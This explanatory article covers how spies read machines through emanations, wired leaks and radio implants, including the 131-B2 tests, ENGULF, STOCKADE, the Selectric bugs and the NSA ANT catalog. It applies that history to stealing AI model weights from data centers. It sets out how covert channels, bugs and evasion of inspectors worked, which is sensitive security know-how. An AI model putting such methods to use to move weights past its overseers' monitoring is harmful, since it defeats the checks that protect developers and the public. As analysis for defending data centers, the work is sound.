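# What spies needed to collect emanations from machines, and what this means for AI data centers

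## What does a spy need in order to read a machine from outside it?

Electrical and mechanical equipment gives off radio waves, faint sounds and flickers of light as it works, and the current it draws changes slightly. Some of these signals vary with the information the equipment is handling, and a spy who records them can sometimes reconstruct that information without opening the machine or logging in to it. Engineers at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, discovered the effect by accident during the Second World War while testing a cipher machine. Spies have since used it, along with hidden devices, against typewriters, cipher machines and computer screens. The data centers that train and run AI models are now a plausible target. Their exposure depends mostly on how close a spy has to get and how much data the spy can extract.

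### Why working equipment leaks

An *emanation* is any signal that equipment gives off unintentionally. *Background on TEMPEST* (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), a memo from the US Congress's research service, gives the example of typing. The keys of a keyboard do not all sound alike, so a recording of someone typing a password can be enough to recover the keystrokes, even if the user tells nobody the password and nobody tampers with the computer.

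Electronics leak for a more basic reason, which is that a changing current produces a changing electromagnetic field. The field travels outward as a radio wave, and any conductor in its path picks up a weak copy. Digital equipment works by switching currents on and off, so it produces these waves whenever it computes. *TEMPEST*, a 1972 article by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, that was declassified in 2007, compares the emissions to "tiny radio broadcasts".

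A spy can read a machine from outside only if its emanations vary with the data. By 1955 engineers had altered some teletypewriters so that all the relays moved at once, which produced one spike per character instead of five small ones. This didn't help much, because the size of the spike changed with the character and analysts could still read it quickly. On cipher machines with rotors, the voltage on the power line varied with the number of rotors turning.

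TEMPEST began as the US government's codename for this problem. Jaikaran and Benson quote the official definition, the "investigation, study, and control of unintentional compromising emanations" from telecommunications and information equipment. IEEE's overview *Tempest / Data Security* explains that the word is also used more loosely for both the threat and the standards that equipment must meet to suppress it. Most of those standards are still classified. Senator Ron Wyden's office released the memo with a letter in which Wyden (2026) warned that adversaries could use the same methods to steal strategically important technology from US companies, though he cited no case of such a theft.

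### Four kinds of access

Whatever the signal, the spy needs some physical way to reach it. Four conditions cover the known methods.

*Proximity* means having a receiver, such as an antenna, a microphone or a probe, near the target. How near depends on the signal. According to the NSA article, radio emissions can in some cases be picked up from half a mile away or more. Sound is much harder to pick up from a distance. A sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone usually spoils the recording, and shotgun microphones work at hundreds of feet only if nothing blocks the path to the machine. In practice, an acoustic attack needs a microphone in the same room, which can be the one in a telephone left off the hook.

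An *implant* is hardware that the spy secretly adds to the target's equipment or building, like the radio devices that Soviet technicians hid in typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow. It lets the spy collect the signal where it is strongest. Unlike an emanation, an implant can also be designed to select which information it sends.

*Illumination* means aiming a radio beam at a target so that the reflection carries information back. In 1945 the Soviets gave the US ambassador a carved wooden Great Seal of the United States, and in 1952 Americans found a listening device under the eagle's beak. Lawlor, in *Unintentional Emanations and TEMPEST*, compares the device to RFID door cards, which have no battery and respond only when a reader's radio field reaches them.

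A *conductive path* is a cable, pipe or other conductor that carries the signal out of the protected area. The conductor doesn't have to be connected to the machine, because an emission can induce a copy of itself in a power line, telephone line or water pipe that runs nearby. According to the NSA article, the signal can travel a mile or more along such paths. Possible paths in a data center include power cables, metal cooling pipes and even the cooling water, according to *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

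One operation can need several of these. The Great Seal device was an implant that worked only with a transmitter aimed at it and a receiver in range of the reflection. The typewriter devices sent their own signals, so they needed no beam, but someone still had to listen from nearby.

The standard defenses correspond fairly well to the conditions. Jaikaran and Benson describe four: distancing, shielding, filtering and masking. Distancing keeps the receiver farther away. Shielding encloses the equipment, or the whole room, in metal. Filters, as the NSA article uses the word, remove the unwanted signal from power and signal lines before those lines leave the building. Masking obscures the signal by running many machines at once, and is the only one of the four that leaves the spy's access unchanged. An early US rule let a station choose between controlling a zone of 200 feet around its cipher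 equipment and running at least ten teletypewriters at once. The 200 feet was the largest zone that most stations could reasonably control, and was not based on measurements of what a spy could pick up.

Jaikaran and Benson doubt that spies often need to collect emanations, because ordinary hacking works so well. They allow for exceptions, and a target that has shut out ordinary hackers would presumably be one. They also write that a spy might still prefer passive collection because it avoids the need to place a sensor nearby. This is less convincing, since each of their own general examples has a microphone or sensor near the device, or an antenna at most a mile away. Passive collection spares the spy from tampering with the machine, but the spy still needs a place to listen from.

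### Leaking by accident and sending on purpose

A *side channel* is an accidental leak from a machine, such as the sound of typing, and the spy has to infer the secret from it. The usual worry with AI hardware is that an attacker will measure a chip's electromagnetic or power emissions and work out an encryption key from them. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the threat this way.

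In a *covert channel*, something inside the target deliberately transmits over a route that the owner does not know about or does not watch. The sender may be an implant or a hostile program. In its glossary entry *covert channel*, NIST, the US standards agency, describes "two cooperating entities" that pass information against the system's security policy. NIST is referring to channels within a single system, but security researchers also use the term when the cooperating entities are a sender inside a building and a receiver outside it.

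The same physical effect can serve for either. A processor draws more current when it works harder, and the change shows up on the power line. A spy who watches the line and tries to guess what the processor is computing is using a side channel. Guri and colleagues, in an experiment that MIRI's survey cites, instead had software vary the processor's power consumption on purpose, and sent about 1,000 bits per second down the line without adding any hardware. That is a covert channel. (The vocabulary is not tidy. MIRI's title says "side channels", but the adversary in the survey is the data center's own operator, who hides transmitters from inspectors.)

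A spy on a side channel can recover only data that leaves a distinguishable mark on the machine's emissions. Nobody designed those emissions to be read, and they are often so faint that the spy needs many recordings of the same operation. A covert sender can pick the file, choose a quiet frequency, add error correction and resend whatever got lost. But someone has to get the sender inside first, and a guard or an inspector may then find it.

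### Distance and noise

Radio waves from a small source spread out over a growing sphere. The sphere's area grows with the square of its radius, so in free space the power that a given antenna receives falls with the square of the distance. The same antenna receives a hundredth of the power when it is ten times as far away.

Engineers measure such losses in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. Kuhn, a Cambridge computer scientist, gives the rule as a loss of 20 dB for every tenfold increase in distance in *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations*, a proposal for public emission standards. A signal therefore loses 40 dB between 1 meter and 100 meters, leaving one ten-thousandth of its power.

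Buildings usually weaken the signal a spy receives. The weakening of a signal by distance, walls or shielding is called *attenuation*, and Kuhn collects measured values: 3.8 dB for a double plasterboard wall, 7 dB for 20 centimeters of concrete block, and 5 to 45 dB for whole buildings at lower frequencies. One model of an ordinary office floor gives about 33 dB of attenuation for each tenfold increase in distance, compared with 20 dB under the inverse-square rule. The rule also fails very close to a chip, where the field drops off even faster, so moving a probe a few centimeters closer can make the signal much stronger.

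The spy can regain some of this. Six small television-type antennas, bundled to fit behind a window or in a van, add about 16 dB in the direction they point. Repetition helps even more. If the same signal repeats, the spy can add up the recordings, and the signal grows faster than the random noise. Every tenfold increase in repetitions adds 10 dB. With a plain antenna 10 meters from a laptop, behind three plasterboard walls, Kuhn recovered readable text from the screen by averaging just 12 frames, or 160 milliseconds of signal.

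By Kuhn's figures, a spy 100 meters from a screen that shows the same picture for a thousand frames loses 40 dB to distance and perhaps 5 dB to a wall or two, but gains 16 dB from the antennas and 30 dB from averaging. Reception is then roughly as good as with a simple antenna 1 meter away that catches the picture once. The gain from averaging is possible only because the screen repaints the same image dozens of times a second, so a spy could not get it from a machine that handles a piece of data once.

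This arithmetic does not apply to a conductive path, because a signal in a wire does not spread over a sphere. That is why the NSA article gives a longer range for signals carried by wires and pipes than for signals in air.

What the receiver needs in the end is a signal it can tell apart from the background noise, and the strength of the one against the other also sets a limit on speed. The Shannon–Hartley theorem states that limit:

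C = B × log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the capacity, the highest rate in bits per second at which the channel can carry data with an error rate as low as the receiver requires. B is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the signal's frequency range. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the signal's power divided by the noise's, written as a plain ratio and not in decibels. log₂(x) is the power to which 2 must be raised to get x, so log₂(4) is 2. A channel 1,000 hertz wide with a signal three times as powerful as the noise can carry at most 1,000 × log₂(1 + 3) = 2,000 bits per second.

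The two pieces of physics fit together. Take the same 1,000 hertz, start with a strong signal at 1 meter, and walk the receiver away through free space with the noise unchanged:

| Distance | Loss | Signal-to-noise ratio | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0 dB | 1,023 | 10,000 bits per second |
| 10 m | 20 dB | 10.2 | about 3,490 bits per second |
| 100 m | 40 dB | 0.10 | about 140 bits per second |

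The first hundredfold loss of power removes about two thirds of the capacity. The next removes 96% of what remains, because once the signal is weaker than the noise, capacity falls almost in proportion to power. Capacity never quite reaches zero, and a wide band can make up for a weak signal. According to a calculation in MIRI's survey, a defender has to push the signal about 62 dB below the noise to limit a band of 1 gigahertz (a billion hertz) to 1,000 bits per second. Very low frequencies can pass even through a metal enclosure, but they have so little bandwidth that they carry almost no information.

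C is an upper limit, and reaching it requires a sender that encodes its data well for that particular channel. A covert transmitter can come reasonably close. Nobody encodes the data in an accidental leak, so the formula gives the most that could get through but is a poor guide to how much a spy will actually learn.

### Why the size of a model matters

An AI model consists largely of its *weights*, the numbers learned during training that encode its core capabilities (RAND, 2024). Training them can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief who copies the weights avoids nearly all of that cost and, with enough chips and the model's design, can run the model without the owner's restrictions. RAND thinks the design is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights themselves.

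They are also very large. The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their models, but Chinese developers release their weights publicly, which gives a sense of scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* when the model came out in July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for its successor, lists the same parameter count. The size in bytes depends on how precisely the files record each number. At 16 bits each, 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 5.6 terabytes, and at 4 bits they would fill 1.4 terabytes. A terabyte or more is a reasonable working estimate for a frontier model.

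RAND says the weights' size helps the defender because it makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. IAPS agrees that nobody can memorize a terabyte or read it out over the phone, and that it is harder to move in secret, but still lists covert channels among the ways weights could leave a data center. How much the size protects them depends on the channel's speed. By MIRI's estimate, even a model with a fortieth of Kimi K3's parameters would take over three years to get out at 5,000 bits per second. A 256-bit encryption key would take less than two seconds on the slowest channel in the table above.

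## Which operations worked by nearby listening or along a wire?

The best-documented distances come from people reading their own side's machine. The 131-B2, a mixer that Bell Labs was testing during the Second World War, enciphered teletype messages by combining each character with a character of key, often from a paper tape that the operators used only once. If such a tape is truly random, no amount of computing will break the cipher. But the message had to enter the mixer unenciphered, and the relays inside gave off a small electrical spike whenever they moved. A teletype character consists of five on-or-off units. According to Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher equipment, the five relays moved at slightly different moments, so anyone who could see the spikes could work out the character.

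The Army's Signal Corps, which relied on the mixer, doubted that this would work outside a laboratory. Bell engineers therefore moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet across the road from a Signal Corps cipher center, and recorded its signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had about 75% of the plaintext. According to the NSA article, few later attempts have been as fast.

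Bell then built a shielded and filtered version of the mixer. The Signal Corps turned it down because the shielding trapped heat and the Army would have had to send every machine back for rebuilding. The Signal Corps instead advised commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centers. That zone extended 50 feet in each direction, so a spy listening from the same distance as in the Varick Street test would have been about 30 feet outside it. The 200-foot rule came years later, after the CIA rediscovered the problem in 1951. The CIA had read plaintext from the same model of mixer about a quarter of a mile down its signal line, the cable that carried the enciphered output away.

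Neither case involved an enemy. The Bell engineers knew the machine thoroughly, and no guard was looking for them. Their results show that collection was physically possible at those distances, but not that a foreign service ever did it.

The Americans went on to test much of their other equipment. A classified NSA lecture from the early 1970s gives most of the results:

| What the Americans tested | Path | Distance |
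|---|---|---|
| 131-B2 mixer | Air | About 80 feet |
| 131-B2 mixer | Signal line | About a quarter of a mile |
| Ordinary teletypewriters and mixers | Air | Difficult much beyond 200 feet |
| Flexowriter, an automatic typewriter | Air | Typically over 1,000 feet, at most 3,200 |
| Magnetic fields around relays | Air | Gone within about 30 feet |
| Mixers rebuilt to run on very low voltage | Air | Nothing detectable beyond 20 feet |

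The range through the air evidently depended heavily on the machine. British officials worried about a longer distance than the Americans' 200 feet, and the historian Aldrich writes of cipher machines radiating their plaintext up to 200 yards. Designers could greatly reduce the signals at the source, as they did with the low-voltage mixers. Some of the mixers' components had previously given off signals that a spy could in theory have used from half a mile away. But users worried that low voltages would make the equipment unreliable, and almost all the installations lacked the full protection.

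### Why a wire reaches farther than the air

In open space, moving a receiver from 80 feet to a quarter of a mile away weakens the signal by about 24 dB, leaving less than half a percent of the power received at 80 feet. A quarter of a mile of ordinary telephone cable weakens a signal at speech frequencies by less than 1 dB.

A conductor guides the wave instead of letting it spread. Most of the energy travels along the cable, close to the metal, so a spy at the other end receives most of what entered, minus what the metal and its insulation turn into heat.

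Those losses also build up differently. Loss in a cable is proportional to its length, so if a signal loses 2 dB over one kilometer, it loses 20 dB over ten. In the air, it loses 20 dB with each tenfold increase in distance, so much of the loss occurs in the first few meters. Across a street or a few city blocks, a signal loses much less in a cable than in the air. Over a long enough distance it loses more in the cable, unless someone has installed amplifiers along it. The highest frequencies in a sharp spike also fade sooner in a cable than the rest.

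A cable also lets the spy choose where to work. Guards can patrol the area around a building, but its telephone or telegraph line continues under streets and through exchanges that the guards do not control.

One advantage for the defender is that the cable leaves the building at a known point. After the CIA's discovery, American technicians put filters on the power and signal lines of the 131-B2. The filters worked fairly well against the conducted signals but did not reduce the radio emissions. Signal lines are harder to filter than power lines because the filter has to let the enciphered message through while blocking a faint copy of the plaintext traveling with it, which the NSA lecturer admitted was difficult.

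### ENGULF and the embassy telephone

In the operations ENGULF and STOCKADE, one government read another's traffic. Accounts of both rest largely on *Spycatcher*, the 1987 memoir of Peter Wright, a scientist at MI5, Britain's domestic security service. Historians also rely on it.

Wright was in a position to know. The National Archives' *The Spycatcher affair* describes him as a retired senior officer whose book drew a strong government response. *To Catch a Spy*, a review by the CIA's chief historian (Robarge, 2025), recounts how Margaret Thatcher's government tried to suppress the book from 1985 to 1991. This response makes it unlikely that Wright made everything up, but it does not confirm the details of any one operation, because the government was also defending the principle that former officers keep quiet.

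ENGULF dates from 1956, the year of the Suez crisis, and targeted the Hagelin cipher machine at the Egyptian embassy in London. A Hagelin is a mechanical device with a row of wheels that the clerk has to set to agreed positions before using it. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, lacked the computing power to decrypt the machine's messages without help. By Wright's account, the solution was to listen to the clerk resetting the wheels each morning.

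That required a microphone in the cipher room. The Post Office, a government department that then ran Britain's telephones, created a fault on the embassy's lines. Technicians went in as repairmen and altered a telephone near the machine so that its microphone stayed live when the receiver was down. The embassy's telephone line carried the clicks out of the building. The clicks revealed the positions of only some of the wheels, but this cut the remaining work enough for GCHQ to read the messages.

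So ENGULF needed people inside the embassy, if only briefly, and an altered telephone that stayed there, but it did not need anyone to listen from nearby. An NSA test on the keyboard of a small cipher machine, the KL-15, showed that the listener could be far from the microphone. Testers put the machine a few feet from a telephone at Fort Meade in Maryland and recorded the sound from another telephone about 25 miles away. Each key still had its own recognizable sound, even though the telephone system had encrypted and decrypted the call along the way.

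A filter would not have helped the Egyptians much, because a telephone line is supposed to carry sound. They could have kept telephones out of the cipher room instead.

### STOCKADE and the embassy cable

Crypto Museum lists STOCKADE as a joint MI5 and GCHQ operation that let them read French cipher traffic to and from the French embassy in London from 1960 to 1963. The operation required no visit to the embassy. Britain was trying to join the European Economic Community, and the government wanted to know the French negotiating position. GCHQ had tried and failed to break the French diplomatic cipher.

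Wright and an assistant, Tony Sale, then noticed that the enciphered traffic from the embassy carried a second, much fainter signal. They built equipment to recover it, and it turned out to be plaintext.

The NSA lecturer described two ways plaintext can leak onto the line that carries the cipher. Currents in the circuits that handle plaintext may induce a weak copy of themselves in the outgoing line, where it will "hitchhike" on the cipher signal. Or the plaintext may slightly disturb the cipher pulses themselves, making some of them a little taller, later or differently shaped. The intended recipient never notices, because a teleprinter only has to distinguish on from off. A spy who records the exact shape of every pulse can try to match the irregularities to the letters typed at the sending end.

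A hitchhiking signal removes most of the practical difficulty of listening from across the street. A spy near the target has to hide and use small, portable equipment. With a hitchhiking signal, the spy can record the cipher traffic anywhere it passes, which could be very far away if the message goes out by radio, and analyze it in a full laboratory. The lecturer thought the implications would be profound if the fault were common, but knew of no proven case in which anyone had used it against American traffic. If Wright's account is correct, the British had by then spent about three years using it against an ally.

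The British had an unusual advantage because their own Post Office ran the network the embassy depended on. STOCKADE required access to the line instead of the building, and the British could reach the cable without trespassing or breaking in. A foreign service in London would have had to find a way to tap it in secret.

The two operations were probably not isolated cases. Easter (2021), a historian of intelligence, finds that such emissions became an important source of intelligence for the NSA and GCHQ, particularly on developing countries and NATO allies. He also finds that the Soviet Union used emissions from cipher machines in Western embassies in Moscow to read the embassies' diplomatic traffic.

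### Why passive collection leaves nothing to find

A security team searching a building for bugs looks for things that do not belong there, such as a transmitter or an extra wire. Transmitters are especially risky for the spy because a searcher with a radio receiver can pick up their signal. The CIA described bugs with remote-control switches that let the spy turn them off during inspections.

Purely passive collection adds nothing to the target and doesn't change it, because the machine leaks whether or not anyone is listening. An inspector could take the French cipher equipment apart and learn that it leaked, but not that the British had recorded the leak. The only sign afterwards might be that the British seemed suspiciously well informed.

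In 1962 an American officer in Japan was checking the 200-foot zone around a small cipher center when he noticed an antenna hidden under the eaves of a carport across the street, perhaps 100 feet away. Its wires ran through the wall of a hospital that the Japanese government controlled. One television antenna on the hospital roof pointed at the cipher center, while all the others pointed toward Tokyo. By the next day the hidden antenna was gone. The NSA article does not identify who put it there or show that anyone used it to read a message.

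Many radio receivers generate a small signal in order to tune, and some of it escapes through the antenna. According to Crypto Museum, MI5 began using this leak in 1958 to locate the radios of Soviet agents in Britain, in an operation called RAFTER. Spies can also tap a cable some distance from the target, which is safer than using an antenna across the street because the target's guards have little reason to look there.

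ENGULF was only partly passive by this standard. The altered telephone sent no radio signal, but a careful technician who opened it could have seen the change. Searches often failed, though. American inspectors found nearly 600 microphones in US buildings overseas and, according to the NSA lecture, sometimes found devices that a dozen earlier inspections had missed.

This distorts the public record. An implant that someone discovers may end up in a museum, while a passive operation usually becomes known only if a participant talks, as Wright did. So the small number of known cases is weak evidence that passive operations were rare. The NSA lecturer estimated that very few American installations were under attack, and that any success was fragmentary, costly and in most places risky. But the lecturer inferred this partly from how hard the Americans found it to collect emanations under field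 conditions. The estimate fits poorly with Easter's account of Moscow, where the Soviets controlled the surroundings and faced much less risk.

### How the machine set the rate

A European teleprinter of the period sent about 50 on-or-off units (bits) per second, and American machines were slightly slower. Each character took about 7.5 units, five for the letter and the rest for the start and stop signals. That makes 6.7 characters a second, or roughly 24,000 in an hour of uninterrupted traffic. The 75% that the Bell engineers recovered would be at most 18,000 characters an hour at that speed, or about 11 kilobytes if stored at five bits each.

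The target machine, not the channel, held the spy to this speed. The NSA lecturer said that in some circumstances an interceptor could amplify the stray signal and feed it directly into another teletypewriter, which printed the message as the target was processing it. An interceptor who kept up with the machine had nothing more to receive. By the Shannon–Hartley formula, a telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise could carry about 30,000 bits per second, or 600 times what a teleprinter produced.

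So 50 bits per second is not the natural speed of a leak. A faster machine processes more data each second, but it won't necessarily leak proportionally more, because each bit lasts for less time and usually puts less energy into the stray signal, making the bit harder to distinguish from noise.

ENGULF yielded far less data than this because the clerk reset the wheels only once a day. The M-209, a common American-built Hagelin with six wheels, has 101,405,850 possible starting positions, so a complete setting is about 27 bits. The microphone in the Egyptian embassy supplied only part of such a setting each morning, and GCHQ had to work out the rest.

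## What did operations with radio implants need?

A spy who relies on emanations can collect only what a machine leaks. Soviet technicians got around this by hiding transmitters in 16 IBM Selectric typewriters bound for the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad (now St. Petersburg). The first went out in 1976. The bugs radioed keystrokes to a nearby listening post until the NSA found them in 1984, in an operation called Project Gunman.

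Maneki (2012), in *Learning from the Enemy*, reconstructed the affair from internal reports and interviews. She was an NSA historian writing about one of her own agency's successes, but the agency had the bugs and its engineers took them apart. The account of how the bugs worked is therefore much better supported than Wright's stories about ENGULF and STOCKADE. The Americans had to infer what happened at the Soviet end, including where the technicians planted the bugs and how they read the results.

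### A tip from another embassy

In August 1983 the NSA learned that a friendly government had found a Soviet bug in its embassy, and the NSA's director sent analysts to look at it. Maneki does not name the country, but Crypto Museum's *IBM Selectric Bug* identifies it as France and places the bug in a teleprinter at the French embassy in Moscow. A 1985 press report, *Soviets Spied on Embassy, French Say*, fits this. It describes a January 11, 1983 message from the embassy telling Paris that all its teleprinters contained bugs. Those machines had arrived between October 1976 and February 1977, so the KGB, the Soviet security service, may have been reading them for about six years. The first bugged American typewriter went to Moscow in the same period.

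According to Maneki, the ally's bug was very different from the ones in the typewriters, though CBS News later called the two operations similar. People without technical training could install it quickly. It was wireless and remotely controlled, and only the best technicians were likely to find it by taking the equipment apart. Making its parts had clearly required a modern industry, which suggested to the analysts that the Soviets had built more.

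The NSA decided to replace the American embassy's electronic equipment and examine the old machines in the United States. President Reagan approved the plan in February 1984. About ten tons of new equipment went in and eleven tons came out. Much of it had to be carried by hand because the Soviets had turned off the power to the elevator. The embassy needed 250 Selectrics, but the NSA could get only 50 and put them in the most sensitive offices.

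On the evening of July 23, 1984, a technician at Fort Meade noticed an extra coil on the power switch of one of the old typewriters. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw circuits inside a metal bar near the keyboard. Six of the 44 typewriters that had come back had bugs. Inspectors trained by the NSA then found seven more bugged typewriters in Moscow and three in Leningrad. The technician said he had been lucky, since after so many X-rays he could easily have missed it.

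### From a keystroke to a radio burst

A Selectric prints with a metal ball that carries all the characters on its surface. For each keystroke, the machine turns and tilts the ball until the right character faces the paper. Six small metal arms, which Maneki calls bails, control this movement. Each arm either moves or stays still, so each position of the ball has its own pattern of six yes-or-no movements. The typewriter was in effect converting every character into a six-bit code before printing it, and the bug read that code:

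1. The Soviets had replaced the six arms with copies that had a strong magnet in the tip, so a keystroke that moved an arm also moved a magnet.
2. Sensors inside a hollowed-out support bar registered which magnets had moved.
3. The electronics in the bar compressed the result into a four-bit word.
4. A small memory, or buffer, collected these words until it held eight, one for each character.
5. A transmitter sent all eight in one short radio burst, at around 30, 60 or 90 megahertz (MHz).

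Several features made the bug hard to notice. The bar looked like a single piece of metal. The bug sent weak bursts at frequencies right beside those of Soviet television stations, whose much stronger signals hid them. The Soviets could also turn the bug off remotely while inspectors were in the building.

The bug was close enough to the typewriter's mechanism to read each movement directly, so it didn't need sound or timing, and the NSA engineers found that it used neither. But when the story broke in 1985, a bugging expert told *Discover* magazine that the Soviets must have recorded the sound of the typing and measured how long the ball took to turn. That would have been a side channel, like the clicks of the Hagelin in ENGULF.

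### What the bug could not read

The bug missed every key that did not move the ball, including space, tab, shift, backspace and the hyphen, which was at the ball's resting position. In Crypto Museum's example, "(room A-23)" would have come through as "8rooma239", with the capital letter lost and the parentheses turned into digits. A reader could still follow most ordinary sentences.

Compression caused a bigger problem. Four bits have only 16 possible patterns, but each half of the ball had 44 characters, so some characters had to share a pattern. Maneki writes that NSA analysts used the laws of probability to work out how the Soviets had probably recovered the text, but does not explain the code. Crypto Museum guesses that the nine most common letters each had their own pattern and the rest shared patterns in small groups.

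Suppose that C, G and W shared one. A reader who received "se", then one of those three letters, then "ret" would know that the word was "secret", because neither G nor W makes a word. Longer passages help more, since the reader also knows what the sentence is about.

The Soviets could discard a third of the bits only because they were stealing English text, which is predictable. The same method would have been much less useful for a list of account numbers and useless for an encryption key, where any character is as likely as any other.

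### Half an hour with each typewriter

The Soviets first needed physical access to the typewriters. According to Maneki, they most likely installed the bugs while Soviet customs held the machines, and there was no indication that any American had helped. Crypto Museum lists Poland as another possible location. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could do the work in half an hour. Crypto Museum's estimate is less than an hour, including unpacking and repacking.

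The Americans sent cipher machines through special courier channels, but they shipped typewriters with the office furniture by ordinary freight, without tamper-evident seals on the packaging. Crypto Museum suggests that the KGB could have chosen which typewriters to bug by looking for TEMPEST modifications. If so, the modifications meant to prevent leaks helped the Soviets identify the typewriters that would handle secrets.

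The NSA guarded the replacements much more closely during shipping. Staff sealed equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets could not copy and wrapped the crates as diplomatic cargo, which customs officials were not supposed to inspect. The staples had microscopic markings, and light sensors recorded when anyone opened a trailer. As far as the NSA knows, nobody interfered with the shipment. The Soviets took similar precautions. They did not let their own staff use electric typewriters for classified work, and they sent the manual ones abroad in diplomatic pouches.

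The bugs also needed power. Crypto Museum lists the machines by the date they were supplied:

| Date | Moscow | Leningrad | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1976 | 1 | 0 | Battery |
| April 1977 | 2 | 2 | Battery |
| November 1977 | 1 | 0 | Mains |
| February 1982 | 5 | 0 | Mains |
| March 1982 | 0 | 1 | Battery |
| January 1984 | 4 | 0 | Mains |

Batteries run out, and replacing them would have required access to the typewriter again. Later battery models had a test point for checking the charge. Mains-powered bugs avoided the problem, but some needed a modified power switch, and the technician saw the extra coil on a power switch.

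Finally, someone had to receive the signal. The transmitter was weak and sat inside a heavy aluminum typewriter, so Crypto Museum concludes that the listening post was right next to the embassy or even near the room. The early bugs may have needed a relay to reach it. In 1978, inspectors found an antenna in an embassy chimney and could not work out what it was for. It was sized for 60 and 90 MHz, two of the three bands the bugs used, and Crypto Museum thinks it probably relayed their signals.

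CBS reported that antennas hidden in the embassy's walls did this job. Crypto Museum considers that very unlikely because inspectors had searched the building thoroughly. That argument is weak, since the same inspectors missed the implants in the typewriters and failed to explain the chimney antenna. The Soviets certainly needed a receiver close by, and they may also have needed an antenna inside the building. They controlled the city, so neither was especially hard to arrange.

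### Why the 1978 inspection failed

A technician examined the Moscow typewriters in 1978. He assumed a bug would draw power from the machine, so he X-rayed only the switch, the motor and its starting capacitor. Maneki explains that the bugs of that time ran on batteries and left those parts unchanged.

This explanation does not quite fit her own list of dates, which shows that one mains-powered typewriter went to Moscow in November 1977. The technician may never have X-rayed that machine, or its switch may have looked normal, since only some of the mains-powered models had a modified switch. An X-ray of the keyboard would probably have exposed any of the bugged typewriters, as one did six years later.

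Radio searches also failed to find the bug. Much of the inspectors' equipment dated from the 1950s, and each burst ended before their instruments could register it properly. The bug sent bursts only when someone was typing. The Soviets had also designed it to defeat nonlinear detectors, which can find hidden electronics even when the electronics are switched off. Maneki infers that the Soviets knew how American inspection teams worked. Newer instruments that add up energy over time might have caught the signal, but only if the typewriter and the bug were both on and the operator had chosen the right frequency range.

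Unlike STOCKADE, Gunman left evidence that could be found: 16 altered typewriters and a radio signal. The Americans took almost eight years to find the first typewriter, and they were looking because an ally had warned them.

### Twenty bits per second

Someone who types 60 words a minute produces about five characters a second. At four bits per character, the bug had to send

5 × 4 = 20 bits per second

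Steady typing would have filled the 32-bit buffer every 1.6 seconds and given the Soviets 72,000 bits, or 9 kilobytes, an hour.

The typist's speed set the average rate of 20 bits per second, but the radio sent data faster than that during each burst. If a burst lasted a tenth of a second, for example, the transmitter was sending 320 bits per second while it was on and was silent 94% of the time. The Soviets could presumably have sent more data with the same hardware, but longer transmissions would have been easier to detect.

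Despite the low rate, the NSA concluded that the Soviets had probably compromised every document typed on the 16 machines, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Cryptologic Bytes* (2024). The value of those documents is much harder to determine. The FBI tried to find out where each typewriter had been and who had used it, but the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years.

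The shipping dates give a rough upper limit on the volume of data collected. By July 1984, the 16 typewriters had been in the Soviet Union for a combined 60 years or so. If each was in steady use for 1,000 hours a year, which is a generous assumption, the operation would have collected about 540 megabytes, or about one three-thousandth of the size of Kimi K3.

### What a leaked catalog proves

By the 2000s, an office's secrets were mostly on its computers. The best public evidence on radio implants for computers is an internal NSA catalog, *ANT Product Data*, with pages dated 2008 and 2009. It lists tools available to Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA's hacking division. Most pages describe one product, including its price and whether it was ready for use. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* published the catalog in December 2013.

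Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor whose disclosures had begun that June, was probably not the source of the leak, although news reports such as the Christian Science Monitor's *NSA can spy on computers via radio, Snowden leaks show* often credited him. *Are the Shadow Brokers identical with the Second Source?* (2017), a post on the intelligence weblog Electrospaces, points out that *Der Spiegel* did not attribute the catalog to him, although news organizations were usually proud to say when a document came from Snowden. The security expert Schneier (2014), in *The US Intelligence Community has a Third Leaker*, attributes the leak to a second person. The source was still unidentified nearly ten years after the leak, according to *Some new snippets from the Snowden documents* (2023), another Electrospaces post.

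The catalog is very likely genuine, though its anonymous source is a reason for caution. Its pages repeatedly mention *interdiction*, which means intercepting equipment on its way to a customer to tamper with it. NSA's internal article *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010) describes TAO doing this. Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists who worked with Snowden, made it public in a book. If the catalog came from someone other than Snowden, two separate leaks support each other.

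Still, a catalog is weaker evidence than a bug in a laboratory. It shows what engineers offered their colleagues and at what price, but not whom the NSA used a product against or how well it worked. The status lines help somewhat, because they distinguish prototypes from products the NSA had already deployed. Vermont Public's *Report Details NSA's Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data* (2013) also quotes *Der Spiegel*'s warning that the catalog was out of date when it appeared, so it is best read as a minimum for what a leading intelligence service could do in about 2008.

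### Implants in plugs and servers

These are the entries that matter most for a data center:

| Entry | Function | Status |
|---|---|---|
| COTTONMOUTH-I | Radio link hidden in a USB plug | Due January 2009 |
| COTTONMOUTH-II | USB implant that works with a longer-range relay in the same equipment | Due September 2008, needed further integration |
| COTTONMOUTH-III | Radio link hidden in a socket | Due May 2009 |
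| FIREWALK | Collects network traffic and sends some of it out by radio | Prototype due August 2008 |
| IRONCHEF | Restores spy software on a server through a radio implant | Ready for immediate delivery |
| GINSU | Restores spy software on a desktop PC through a hardware implant | Released or deployed |
| DEITYBOUNCE | Reinstalls spy software when a server starts up | Released or deployed |

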